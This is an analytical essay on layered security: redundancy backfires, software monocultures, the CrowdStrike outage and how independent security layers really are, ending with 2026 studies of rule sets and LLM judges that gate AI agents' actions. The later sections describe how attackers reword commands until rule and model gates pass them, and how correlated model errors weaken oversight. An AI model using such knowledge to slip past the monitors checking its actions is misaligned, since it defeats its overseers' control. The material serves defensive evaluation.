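Each extra layer adds code that may have flaws, often needs special privileges, and produces alarms that someone has to read. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, raised a similar objection after the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. According to Bunn and Sagan, guards themselves were responsible for 41% of insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear facilities.

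Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains the objection with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and bring down the plane. The same trade-off applies to security tools. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each layer independently misses 10% of attacks and has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. The result depends on what the flaw gives the attacker.

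| Number of layers | Attacker's chance of success if a flaw gives control of everything | Attacker's chance of success if a flaw disables only its own layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.012% |
| 10 | 4.9% | Almost 0 |

Every additional layer helps if a flaw disables only its own layer. If a flaw gives control of everything, the third layer is still worth adding, because it cuts the chance that an attack gets past every layer from 1% to 0.1%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, while adding a 0.5% chance of a usable flaw. The fourth layer adds the same risk but gains only 0.09 points. On these assumptions, Dung and Mai's ten weak techniques would leave a 4.9% risk, and their single better technique would leave about 1.5%, which is lower than any number of the weaker ones could achieve.

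An engineer deciding whether to add a layer should ask what an attacker could do after taking it over. An intruder who takes over a monitoring tool that only receives copies of logs can read any secrets in those logs and suppress alarms, but if the tool runs with administrator rights on every machine, the intruder can control all of them.

Extra layers can also change how people behave, though this objection is harder to quantify. Sagan calls one such change social shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to do the job. Bunn and Sagan give the example of the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas. Before the shooting, two offices of an FBI-managed task force each thought the other was monitoring the gunman's continuing communications with a suspected terrorist, but neither was. In the software company, the people who run the sandbox might permit a broad list of addresses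 because they expect monitoring to catch any misuse, while the monitoring team ignores minor alarms because it expects the sandbox to block anything serious.

Frequent interruptions make this worse. In the insurance example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. If the errors were independent, an agent that made 20 legitimate requests to finish a job would have about a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Developers who run into these blocks every day will press for looser rules or start approving exceptions without reading them.

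Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a simulation of a growing guard force. When the simulation included the risk of infiltration, security improved at first as the organization hired guards, then declined before reaching the level it wanted. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number grew. The simulation used no field data, so it is better evidence of when extra guards backfire than of how often they do. The assumption is realistic for a small security team, though, because a team of three has no more working hours after buying a fourth tool.

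Sagan's critics thought he had overstated the danger. One of them, Apostolakis, doubted that an extra guard counts as redundancy, because not every guard can necessarily perform the required function. The multiplication rule also requires each layer to be able to perform that function. Some of the backfires that critics of layering describe may involve added layers that could never have stopped the attack in question.

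The objection also doesn't show that one strong protection is enough. Bunn and Sagan warn about guards, but they also advise managers never to rely on a single measure. They cite a study of 120 types of tamper-indicating seal in commercial and government use. Testers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the standard inspections. Bunn and Sagan write that a system with genuine defense in depth can make it very difficult for an insider to get past all the layers.

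The objection also applies to integrated products, because identity, sandboxing and monitoring involve code and privileges whether they are bought together or separately. The objection is strongest against additions to these three, especially those that repeat an existing check or need broad privileges. A second scanner that searches the coding agent's files for malicious instructions is a poor purchase if it runs as an administrator and misses mostly the same instructions as the first. A copy of the logs in an account that the agent's administrators can't edit is a much better purchase, provided that somebody reads it.

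## The software monoculture argument and its critics

The monoculture argument concerns what happens when many companies buy the same software, whereas the cases for integration and for separate layers concern what one company should buy. In farming, a monoculture is a single crop variety grown over a large area, where one disease can destroy all of it. In computing, it is a large group of machines that run the same software and therefore share its flaws.

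### The 2003 report

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known version of the argument. At the time, Windows accounted for 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers, and the seven authors, including Bruce Schneier, considered that dominance a security risk in itself. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had criticized Microsoft during the US government's antitrust case, published the paper but says the authors reached their conclusions independently.

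Geer and colleagues start from the fact that identical programs have identical flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy of Windows has found it in nearly every computer. An attack can then spread easily by itself, because each infected machine attacks others, most of which run the same software. They call this cascade failure and give two worms (programs that copy themselves across networks) as examples, Nimda and Slammer. A fix for the flaw that Slammer used had been available for six months, but many owners hadn't installed it.

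The losses also happen together, so spare copies don't protect against them. A backup server protects a company from a broken disk, but not from a worm that can reach both servers and exploit a flaw they share. Geer and colleagues conclude that only using different kinds of software can protect against a cascade, much as farmers plant more than one crop.

The last part of the argument is about integration. Microsoft had tied its browser and office programs closely to Windows through connections that outsiders couldn't use or replace. The authors argued that this kept the monoculture in place by locking customers in, and added flaws by making the software more complex. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Microsoft's operating systems had an estimated four to six times as much code as competing ones, so they inferred 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That figure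 deserves little weight because it comes from a rule of thumb, not a count of flaws.

Geer and colleagues make a less famous point in the same passage that is more useful to buyers of integrated security products. They observe that engineers pay more attention to security in components that must work with outside software than in components designed to deal only with "friends". An integrated product's sandbox might accept whatever the product's identity tool sends, while another company's sandbox would probably check it.

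The columnist Jon Udell, in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a risk but found the report unsatisfactory. He sided with the technology site The Register, which had argued that the real problem was a badly designed product and that its popularity only magnified the damage. On this view, a well-designed monoculture might be tolerable. This objection weakens the case against Microsoft more than the general argument, since even good software has some flaws and every copy shares them.

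Geer and colleagues wanted governments to stop any operating system from running on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications that other companies needed to connect to its products, and to offer programs such as Office on competing systems. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into operating system and applications companies, because that would create two monopolies. After the report appeared, Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft, though both companies denied that Microsoft had played any role, according to Fisher (2004), in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

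### The cost and limits of variety

*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), published in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, is a debate about the report. Dave Aucsmith, who worked for Microsoft, replied that companies standardize because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and that a company with several systems would have to write its own applications for each. He pointed out that airlines also standardize their fleets, and accept the risk that a design defect could ground a whole type of aircraft.

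The comparison is fair for the airline, but it leaves out the passengers. If a defect grounds their airline's fleet, they can book with another airline only if it flies different aircraft.

Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that most businesses were betting, as Aucsmith would have expected, that diversity would cost more than it returned. Schneier told the magazine that the danger had grown since 2003, but he later changed his mind about much of the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still calls monocultures dangerous but finds three flaws in the case he had helped to make.

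One objection to the monoculture argument is that computers with the same software still have different settings, firewalls and updates. This is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Another objection is that diversity requires expertise. Schneier thinks a single operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff.

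His remaining objection is that a company can't buy enough variety to matter. Potato farmers in South America grow hundreds of varieties, but a company might manage two operating systems, and in his view two is little better than one. Bradner (2004) had already made a similar point. With ten unrelated operating systems, an attack on one would threaten only about 10% of an organization's machines, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three for personal computers. Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, went further in the 2004 debate that Fisher describes. Slammer had measurably slowed the internet by infecting far less than 1% of its machines, so Charney argued that the world would need millions of operating systems.

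Whether a company should run two operating systems instead of one depends on how many machines it can lose and still function. Suppose each operating system has an independent 10% chance per year of a flaw that attackers use against every machine running it. A company with one system has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If it divides them equally between two systems, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. The average loss is 10% of the machines either way. A hospital that can treat patients with half its computers should prefer two systems.

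The hospital should prefer one system if an intruder who controls any machine can easily reach the rest. In that case the 19% is the chance of losing everything. Schneier similarly says that a network is about as secure as its weakest component. Extra security tools can also reduce security if a flaw in any one of them gives an attacker control of everything.

### Mistakes in the settings

Some attacks don't depend on shared code at all. In October 2007 the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers, had experts meet to discuss the risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University (no relation to Schneier, whose name is spelled differently) wrote up the results. Their report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates three kinds of attack:

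- A configuration attack uses a mistake in how someone set up a machine.
- A technology attack uses a flaw in the software itself.
- A trust attack uses one machine's access to others that trust it.

A monoculture helps defend against configuration attacks, because experts can prepare one set of secure settings for everybody, but it makes technology attacks worse. Diversity makes trust attacks easier, because an intruder can choose the weakest machine in a group and use it to reach the others.

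The workshop's advice was therefore to go ahead with the standard desktop and add other defenses against technology attacks. This assumed that configuration attacks were the most common kind. Birman and Schneider admit that the participants saw no data on this, and suggest that the National Security Agency probably had some. They also expected attackers to change methods once the easy mistakes were gone, so a monoculture that was a good idea at first could become riskier later.

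For the software company with the coding agent, a typical configuration mistake would be letting the sandboxed agent connect to too many outside addresses. Its staff are more likely to make such mistakes if they have to learn three suppliers' settings. But if an integrated product's default settings were insecure, every customer that kept them would have the same weakness.

### Making each copy different

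A supplier can also vary the copies of a single product. Many attacks work only if the attacker knows where certain pieces of a program are in memory. Address space randomization puts those pieces in unpredictable places. The program still does the same work, but an attack written for one arrangement will usually fail on another.

Suppose 10,000 machines each pick one of 256 possible memory layouts at random. An attack written for one layout takes over about 39 machines, instead of the 10,000 it would take over without randomization. On most of the other machines, the program probably crashes because the attack sends it to the wrong place in memory.

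Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would include this kind of protection. Naraine (2006) reported in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that Geer felt "total vindication". The announcement also gave his critics some support, because customers got some diversity without a second supplier. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture with automated diversity is a very sensible defense.

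Randomization gives only partial protection. Schneider's workshop report warns that it turns takeovers into crashes, which is little help to a military command system that has to keep running. The protection also depends on chance. In the example above, an attacker who could keep trying against one machine, rearranged after each crash, would have an even chance of succeeding within about 177 attempts. The data a program leaves behind when it crashes may also reveal the arrangement, and researchers had already defeated several randomization schemes by the time of the workshop.

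Randomization can't fix a bad design either. If a web standard allows something dangerous, every program that follows the standard correctly will allow it, however its memory is arranged. Some attacks on AI agents also don't depend on memory addresses. Prompt injection works through the meaning of the text an agent reads, and a stolen token works because it is genuine. A supplier could therefore randomize every copy of its agent security product without stopping these attacks.

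### Why a buyer and society can disagree

A company can make the right choice for itself and still add to a danger for everyone else. In an example with invented numbers, 100 banks each choose one of ten security products. Each product has a 1% chance per year of a failure that stops all the banks using it, and the products fail independently. A stopped bank loses $1 million. The most popular product costs $5,000 a year less to run than the others, because new employees already know it. If 40 or more banks stop at once, payments fail across the country and the public loses $500 million.

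Each bank has reason to buy the popular product, because its own risk is the same with any of the ten and the popular one saves it $5,000. The table compares the result if every bank does so with the result if the banks split evenly among the ten products.

| | All 100 banks use the popular product | Ten banks use each product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank stops in a given year | 1% | 1% |
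| Average number of banks that stop per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one bank stops | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that 40 or more banks stop | 1% | About 2 in a million |
| Extra running costs per year | $0 | $450,000 |
| Average yearly loss to the public | $5 million | About $1,000 |

The even split saves the public almost $5 million a year on average and costs the banks $450,000. Yet no bank has a reason to move first. A bank that switches alone pays the extra $5,000, but the chance of a national failure remains 1% because the other 99 banks still use the popular product.

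The even split isn't always better. If the nine less popular products each had about a 5.5% chance of failing, the banks' extra losses would cancel the benefit to the public. Aucsmith's and Schneier's arguments about cost and expertise are most persuasive in cases like that. The example also treats four failures in the same year as if they happened on the same day, which exaggerates the risk of the even split. However, real products often share components and may not fail independently, which would make the even split riskier than the example suggests.

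In both columns, an insurer that covered the banks' own losses would pay an average of $1 million a year. With the even split, a typical bad year would cost it $10 million. With one product, it would pay nothing in most years and then $100 million all at once, so it would need much larger reserves and would have to charge for them.

In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguish two kinds of correlation. Internal correlation is the tendency of systems within one company to fail together, and it affects whether the company wants insurance. Global correlation is the tendency of different companies to fail together, and it affects what insurers charge. A dishonest employee can damage many systems in one company but usually none elsewhere, so insider attacks have high internal and low global correlation, while worms can have high correlation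 of both kinds.

A company that replaces three security tools with one integrated product may increase its internal correlation, but global correlation depends on how many other companies use the same product. Global correlation would be high if every company bought the same three separate tools, and low if each bought a different integrated product.

*Cyber Security Risk Management* (2011) finds that a firm invests less in protection and insurance than is best for society when risks are correlated and the firm can't fully prove its losses to an insurer. The banks in the example would likewise have little incentive to pay for a backup payment system, because others would get most of the benefit.

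### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a single faulty file stopped computers at companies around the world. CrowdStrike had sent the file, which contained new rules for recognizing attacks, to its Windows sensors at 04:09 UTC. A sensor is the program that CrowdStrike's Falcon uses to monitor each computer.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of rule listed 21 pieces of data, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months this made no difference, because all the earlier rules, including those in the tests, accepted any value for the twenty-first piece, so the sensor never read it. One of the new rules required a specific value. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the file because it was also written for 21 pieces. The sensor then tried to read the missing twenty-first piece, and Windows crashed.

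If an ordinary program makes this mistake, it closes and the computer keeps running. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), security companies put software there so that it can see activity across the whole system, start before malicious software does, and resist intruders with administrator rights who try to switch it off. The supplier then has to be extremely careful, because code in the kernel can't fail and restart like an application.

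CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were offline during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with organizations that run critical services.

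Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the published fix was to start a machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. Microsoft (2024) assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery and released a repair tool. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

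Repairs take longer when many computers crash at once. Suppose a company has 5,000 crashed computers and ten technicians, who each need 15 minutes to fix one. The work takes 125 hours, or more than three working weeks, and some employees wait all that time. If the same 5,000 crashes were spread evenly over a year of 250 working days, each technician would spend half an hour a day on them and hardly anyone would wait.

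The outage is good evidence for Geer and colleagues' claim that losses in a monoculture happen together. It also weakens Schneier's reply that different settings protect machines with the same software. CrowdStrike's customers had different networks, firewalls and policies, but these did little to stop a file that came directly from a supplier they trusted. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor, but not new rule files. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files gradually and given customers more control.

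A company that used CrowdStrike on half its Windows machines and another supplier's monitoring product on the rest would have kept half of them running. Randomization would not have helped, because at best it usually turns a takeover into a crash.

But the outage was a failure of availability, and no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike stated that day, in *To Our Customers and Partners*, that it "was not a cyberattack". The crashes are therefore little evidence of how often attackers take over security suppliers, though a malicious update could have traveled by the same route. The outage also didn't cascade like Slammer, because the machines all received the file from one source and didn't infect each other.

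The outage also isn't evidence that separate layers are safer than an integrated product. A company that bought only monitoring from CrowdStrike, and its identity tool and sandbox from two other suppliers, would have lost its Windows machines in the same way, because the monitoring layer had enough privilege to stop the whole computer, including any other protections running on it. *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, in The New Republic, reports that six weeks before the outage a CrowdStrike vice president told an audience in Washington that the industry could no longer tolerate designs with a single point of failure.

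### Concentration rules for suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to supervise the suppliers that many banks share. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Treasury added five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

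The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee these companies jointly. In International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority argues, much like Geer, that when thousands of firms rely on the same suppliers, one failure can spread across the financial system. The regulators are still working out who should pay for the oversight, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives January 19, 2027 as the deadline for comments.

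The European Union has a similar law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to consider concentration risk before they hand important functions to a technology supplier, and allows European supervisors to oversee the suppliers they designate as critical.

Both approaches are much milder than the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed. They address the gap between private and public interests by supervising the popular supplier while leaving banks free to choose it. This keeps the savings from standardization, but if the supplier fails anyway, its customers will still fail together. Banks also keep their own duties under this oversight. In the UK, a bank that bought identity, sandboxing and monitoring for its agents from AWS would still have to assess that risk itself and plan for AWS's failure.

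## How independent are separate layers in practice?

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the multiplication rule predicts that 1% will get past both. The rule assumes that attacks that get past one layer are no more likely than other attacks to get past the next. Researchers have tested this assumption on ordinary programs since the 1980s, and in 2026 on tools that guard AI agents. The assumption usually fails, and how badly depends largely on how differently the layers work.

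### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Two layers can fail together even if their builders had no contact with each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this happens with programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

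The same reasoning applies to security layers. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to stop, and a typical layer misses 2% of them. The other half are hard, and a typical layer misses 18% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Two layers built independently both miss 0.04% of the easy attacks (0.02 × 0.02) and 3.24% of the hard ones (0.18 × 0.18). On average, 1.64% of attacks get past both, instead of the 1% (0.10 × 0.10) that would if the layers' misses were statistically independent.

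Of the attacks that get past the first layer, 90% are hard, so the second layer misses 16.4% of the attacks that reach it, compared with 10% of attacks in general.

Eckhardt and Lee's general result is short. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen layer misses a particular attack, then across all attacks

chance that both layers miss = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0064, which gives 0.01 + 0.0064 = 0.0164. The variance is zero only if every attack is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They also warned against reading a low failure rate as a sign of independence. Two layers that fail only on the same rare attack have very low miss rates but are completely dependent.

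The multiplication rule's error grows as a company adds layers. Three of these layers would miss 0.29% of attacks together instead of 0.1%, and ten would miss about 180 times as many as the rule predicts. Each new layer still helps, but by less than the rule implies. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the same effect for programs that vote on the right answer. With a spread of difficulty that they considered realistic, and programs that each failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, it would take 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if their failures were independent.

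These figures are averages over a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who can tell which attacks are hard to stop will use only those, and in the example would succeed 3.24% of the time.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both layers come from the same pool of builders, so that an attack that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and considered versions developed by different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and a covariance takes the place of the variance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the same form for an AI model that writes code and a second one that checks it:

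chance that both miss = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and unlike variance, it can be negative. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. The first layer misses 2% of one kind and 18% of the other, and the second layer has the opposite pattern. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but an attack gets past both only 0.36% of the time (0.02 × 0.18), compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The attacker also gains nothing by choosing one kind over the other, since both succeed equally often, and this may matter more for security than the lower miss rate.

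A fixed rule and a language model might each catch attacks that the other misses. A sandbox that allows uploads only to listed addresses will block an upload to any other address, however persuasive the instruction behind it. A language model that reads the agent's edits might notice a harmful change to a file that the sandbox lets the agent edit.

These formulas describe layers that each examine an attack and sometimes get it wrong. They are less useful when one event disables several layers at once. Engineers model that case with the beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure. The beta factor is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other layers. If each of two layers fails 10% of the time and the beta factor is 0.1, the shared cause makes both fail 1% of the time. Coinciding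 failures from separate causes add 0.81% (0.09 × 0.09), for a total of about 1.8%.

Adding layers reduces only the 0.81%. Ten layers with the same shared cause would still all fail 1% of the time. If administrators log in to every product through one identity provider, that provider is a shared cause, and adding products behind the same login would not remove it.

### Programs written separately

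The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

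Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed at once. Going by the paper's statistics, independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests on which two or more programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be zero as well as 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so working in different places had not stopped the teams from making the same mistakes. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer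 shared several faults with the others.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the gain from extra versions may be smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that anyone who relies on several versions should allow for shared errors. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless.

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 different models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and more than half of those 48 never failed in a million later tests. Still, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

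Most of the failing programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had each failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed exactly the same tests.

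Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. Voting was especially good at limiting the effect of the worst programs. The least reliable one failed more than 10,000 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs brought 43% of the benefit it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five brought 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the wording of the request hardly helped.

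Two of their other findings weaken the case for buying layers for variety. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and attackers often look for such inputs. The best combination of two models also solved slightly fewer problems correctly than the best single model, 97% against 98%.

That last comparison doesn't carry over directly to security, because two wrong programs can outvote a right one, whereas a single security layer can usually block an action. A weak second layer therefore can't cancel a strong first one, though it can raise more false alarms. The programs' tendency to go wrong in the same places does carry over. When Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs, they found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

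### Rules and language models guarding an agent

Security researchers have asked the same question about antivirus software. Yang cites studies by Bishop and colleagues (2011) and Gashi and colleagues (2013) that ran different companies' engines on the same inputs to see how much combining them helped. In a study dated October 2026, Yang asks the question about agents, and that study is the most direct evidence on how the layers in this market fail.

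The study examines gates, which check an agent's proposed action and decide whether it may go ahead. Yang assembled 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings, of which 560 were labelled harmful enough to block. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic. Each judge read the action and answered allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a human.

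The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both. The actual figure was 1.3%, or 7 out of 560. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so a buyer who assumed independence would expect 1.1% to get past both Haiku and Opus. The actual figure was 5.2%, or 29 actions, which is almost five times as many.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of fully independent layers that would let through the same share of attacks:

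equivalent layers = ln(share that all layers miss) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the two layers together protect as well as about 1.3 independent layers. On the same scale, the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's kind of overlap (a joint miss rate of 1.64% instead of 1%) gives about 1.8 layers, and the pair with opposite weaknesses gives about 2.4.

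The table gives the result for every pair. A request for human review counts as a miss because some companies have nobody available to answer it. Each percentage in the second column is the product of the two gates' miss rates.

| Pair of gates | Expected to get past both if independent | Got past both | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.09 |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.03 |
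| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.88 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.44 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku | 1.3% | 5.5% | 1.34 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 1.5% | 6.3% | 1.32 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 2.6% | 9.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 2.1% | 9.5% | 1.22 |

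The rules and any one judge together count as close to two independent layers, while any two judges count as well under two. All four judges together count as 1.65 layers, fewer than the rules with any one judge.

On this scale, two layers that overlap completely score exactly 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 5% of attacks, the other misses 50%, and the worse layer also misses everything the better one misses, the pair scores about 1.6 even though the worse layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score next to each result. For the pairs in the table, that minimum is between 1.01 and 1.17, so unequal miss rates do not explain the gap between the two groups.

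Yang also measured how many more harmful actions an additional gate would catch. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, he counted the harmful actions that got past all three. In total, the rules caught 86 of these actions and the remaining judge caught 22.

A gate's own detection rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An add-on pack of cloud rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any set of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught almost everything the pack added. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, caught nine that had escaped three judges.

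Why the judges fail together is less clear. Yang tried to separate attacks that are hard for any judge from weaknesses peculiar to language models. The difficulty of the attacks explained 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once less often than plain ones did, the opposite of what he expected.

### How far the result can be trusted

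The good result for rules and judges is based on small numbers. Seven shared misses out of 560 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%, so the rules and Opus could share as many misses as independent layers would, somewhat fewer, or noticeably more. Yang set a test in advance for declaring a pair independent, and no pair passed it. He concludes that he detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but that independence "was not established". The evidence for overlap between judges is much stronger because it includes far more shared misses.

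The test also favored the rules because they and all three collections of actions come from AgentTrust, a security tool that Yang develops. The project had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules after another exposed gaps. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in the third collection, which covers areas they were not written for: cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains.

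On that collection, independence between layers helped little, because a layer that misses 53% of attacks lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if their misses are unrelated. A software company whose agent mostly works in the cloud would need rules written for the cloud before the figures in the table were of much use to it.

Yang then ran the rules and the three Claude models on dangerous shell scripts that another team had collected. Every gate missed more than half of them. The rule pairs again did better than the judge pairs, but they were slightly less than halfway from complete overlap to independence. On Yang's own collections, they had been most or all of the way there. The rule pairs' advantage therefore seems fairly robust, but its size may depend on the collection.

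The most important limit is that nobody was trying to beat the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, then reword it until the judge accepts it too. Such an attacker looks for the 1.3% that gets past both, however rare it is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around a chat model with attacks that adapted to each one. No pair of safeguards had failures that overlapped measurably less than those from two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model.

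The results also depend on how requests for human review are scored. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. If a reviewer catches all of them, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of harmful actions and is easily the best judge. If nobody reviews them and they go ahead, it misses 9.8% and is about as good as Opus. Switching between these two scoring methods reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A team of three should probably assume that it will not answer every review request in time.

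### A different supplier or a different mechanism

Buyers who worry about shared weaknesses often look for products from different suppliers, an approach called vendor diversity. Mechanism diversity means using protections that work in different ways, such as a fixed rule and a language model. In Yang's data, mechanism diversity is far more effective than vendor diversity.

He tested this with a fifth judge from a third company, DeepSeek. Pairs of DeepSeek and one of the other four judges were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 independent layers, while pairs of Anthropic's own models were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.32. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 reached only 1.26, even though their companies are on different continents. DeepSeek combined with the rules reached 1.83.

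The other pairs with GPT-5.5 scored a little higher than the all-Anthropic pairs, but this is only weak evidence that a second vendor helps, because GPT-5.5's answers came from an older run with larger batches and no record of the exact model version. Yang reports no advantage from mixing vendors in the runs with good records.

Studies of language models in other settings have found similar results. Yang reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models from different vendors were both wrong, they gave the same answer in most cases. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continues, a second vendor's judge will add less protection each year.

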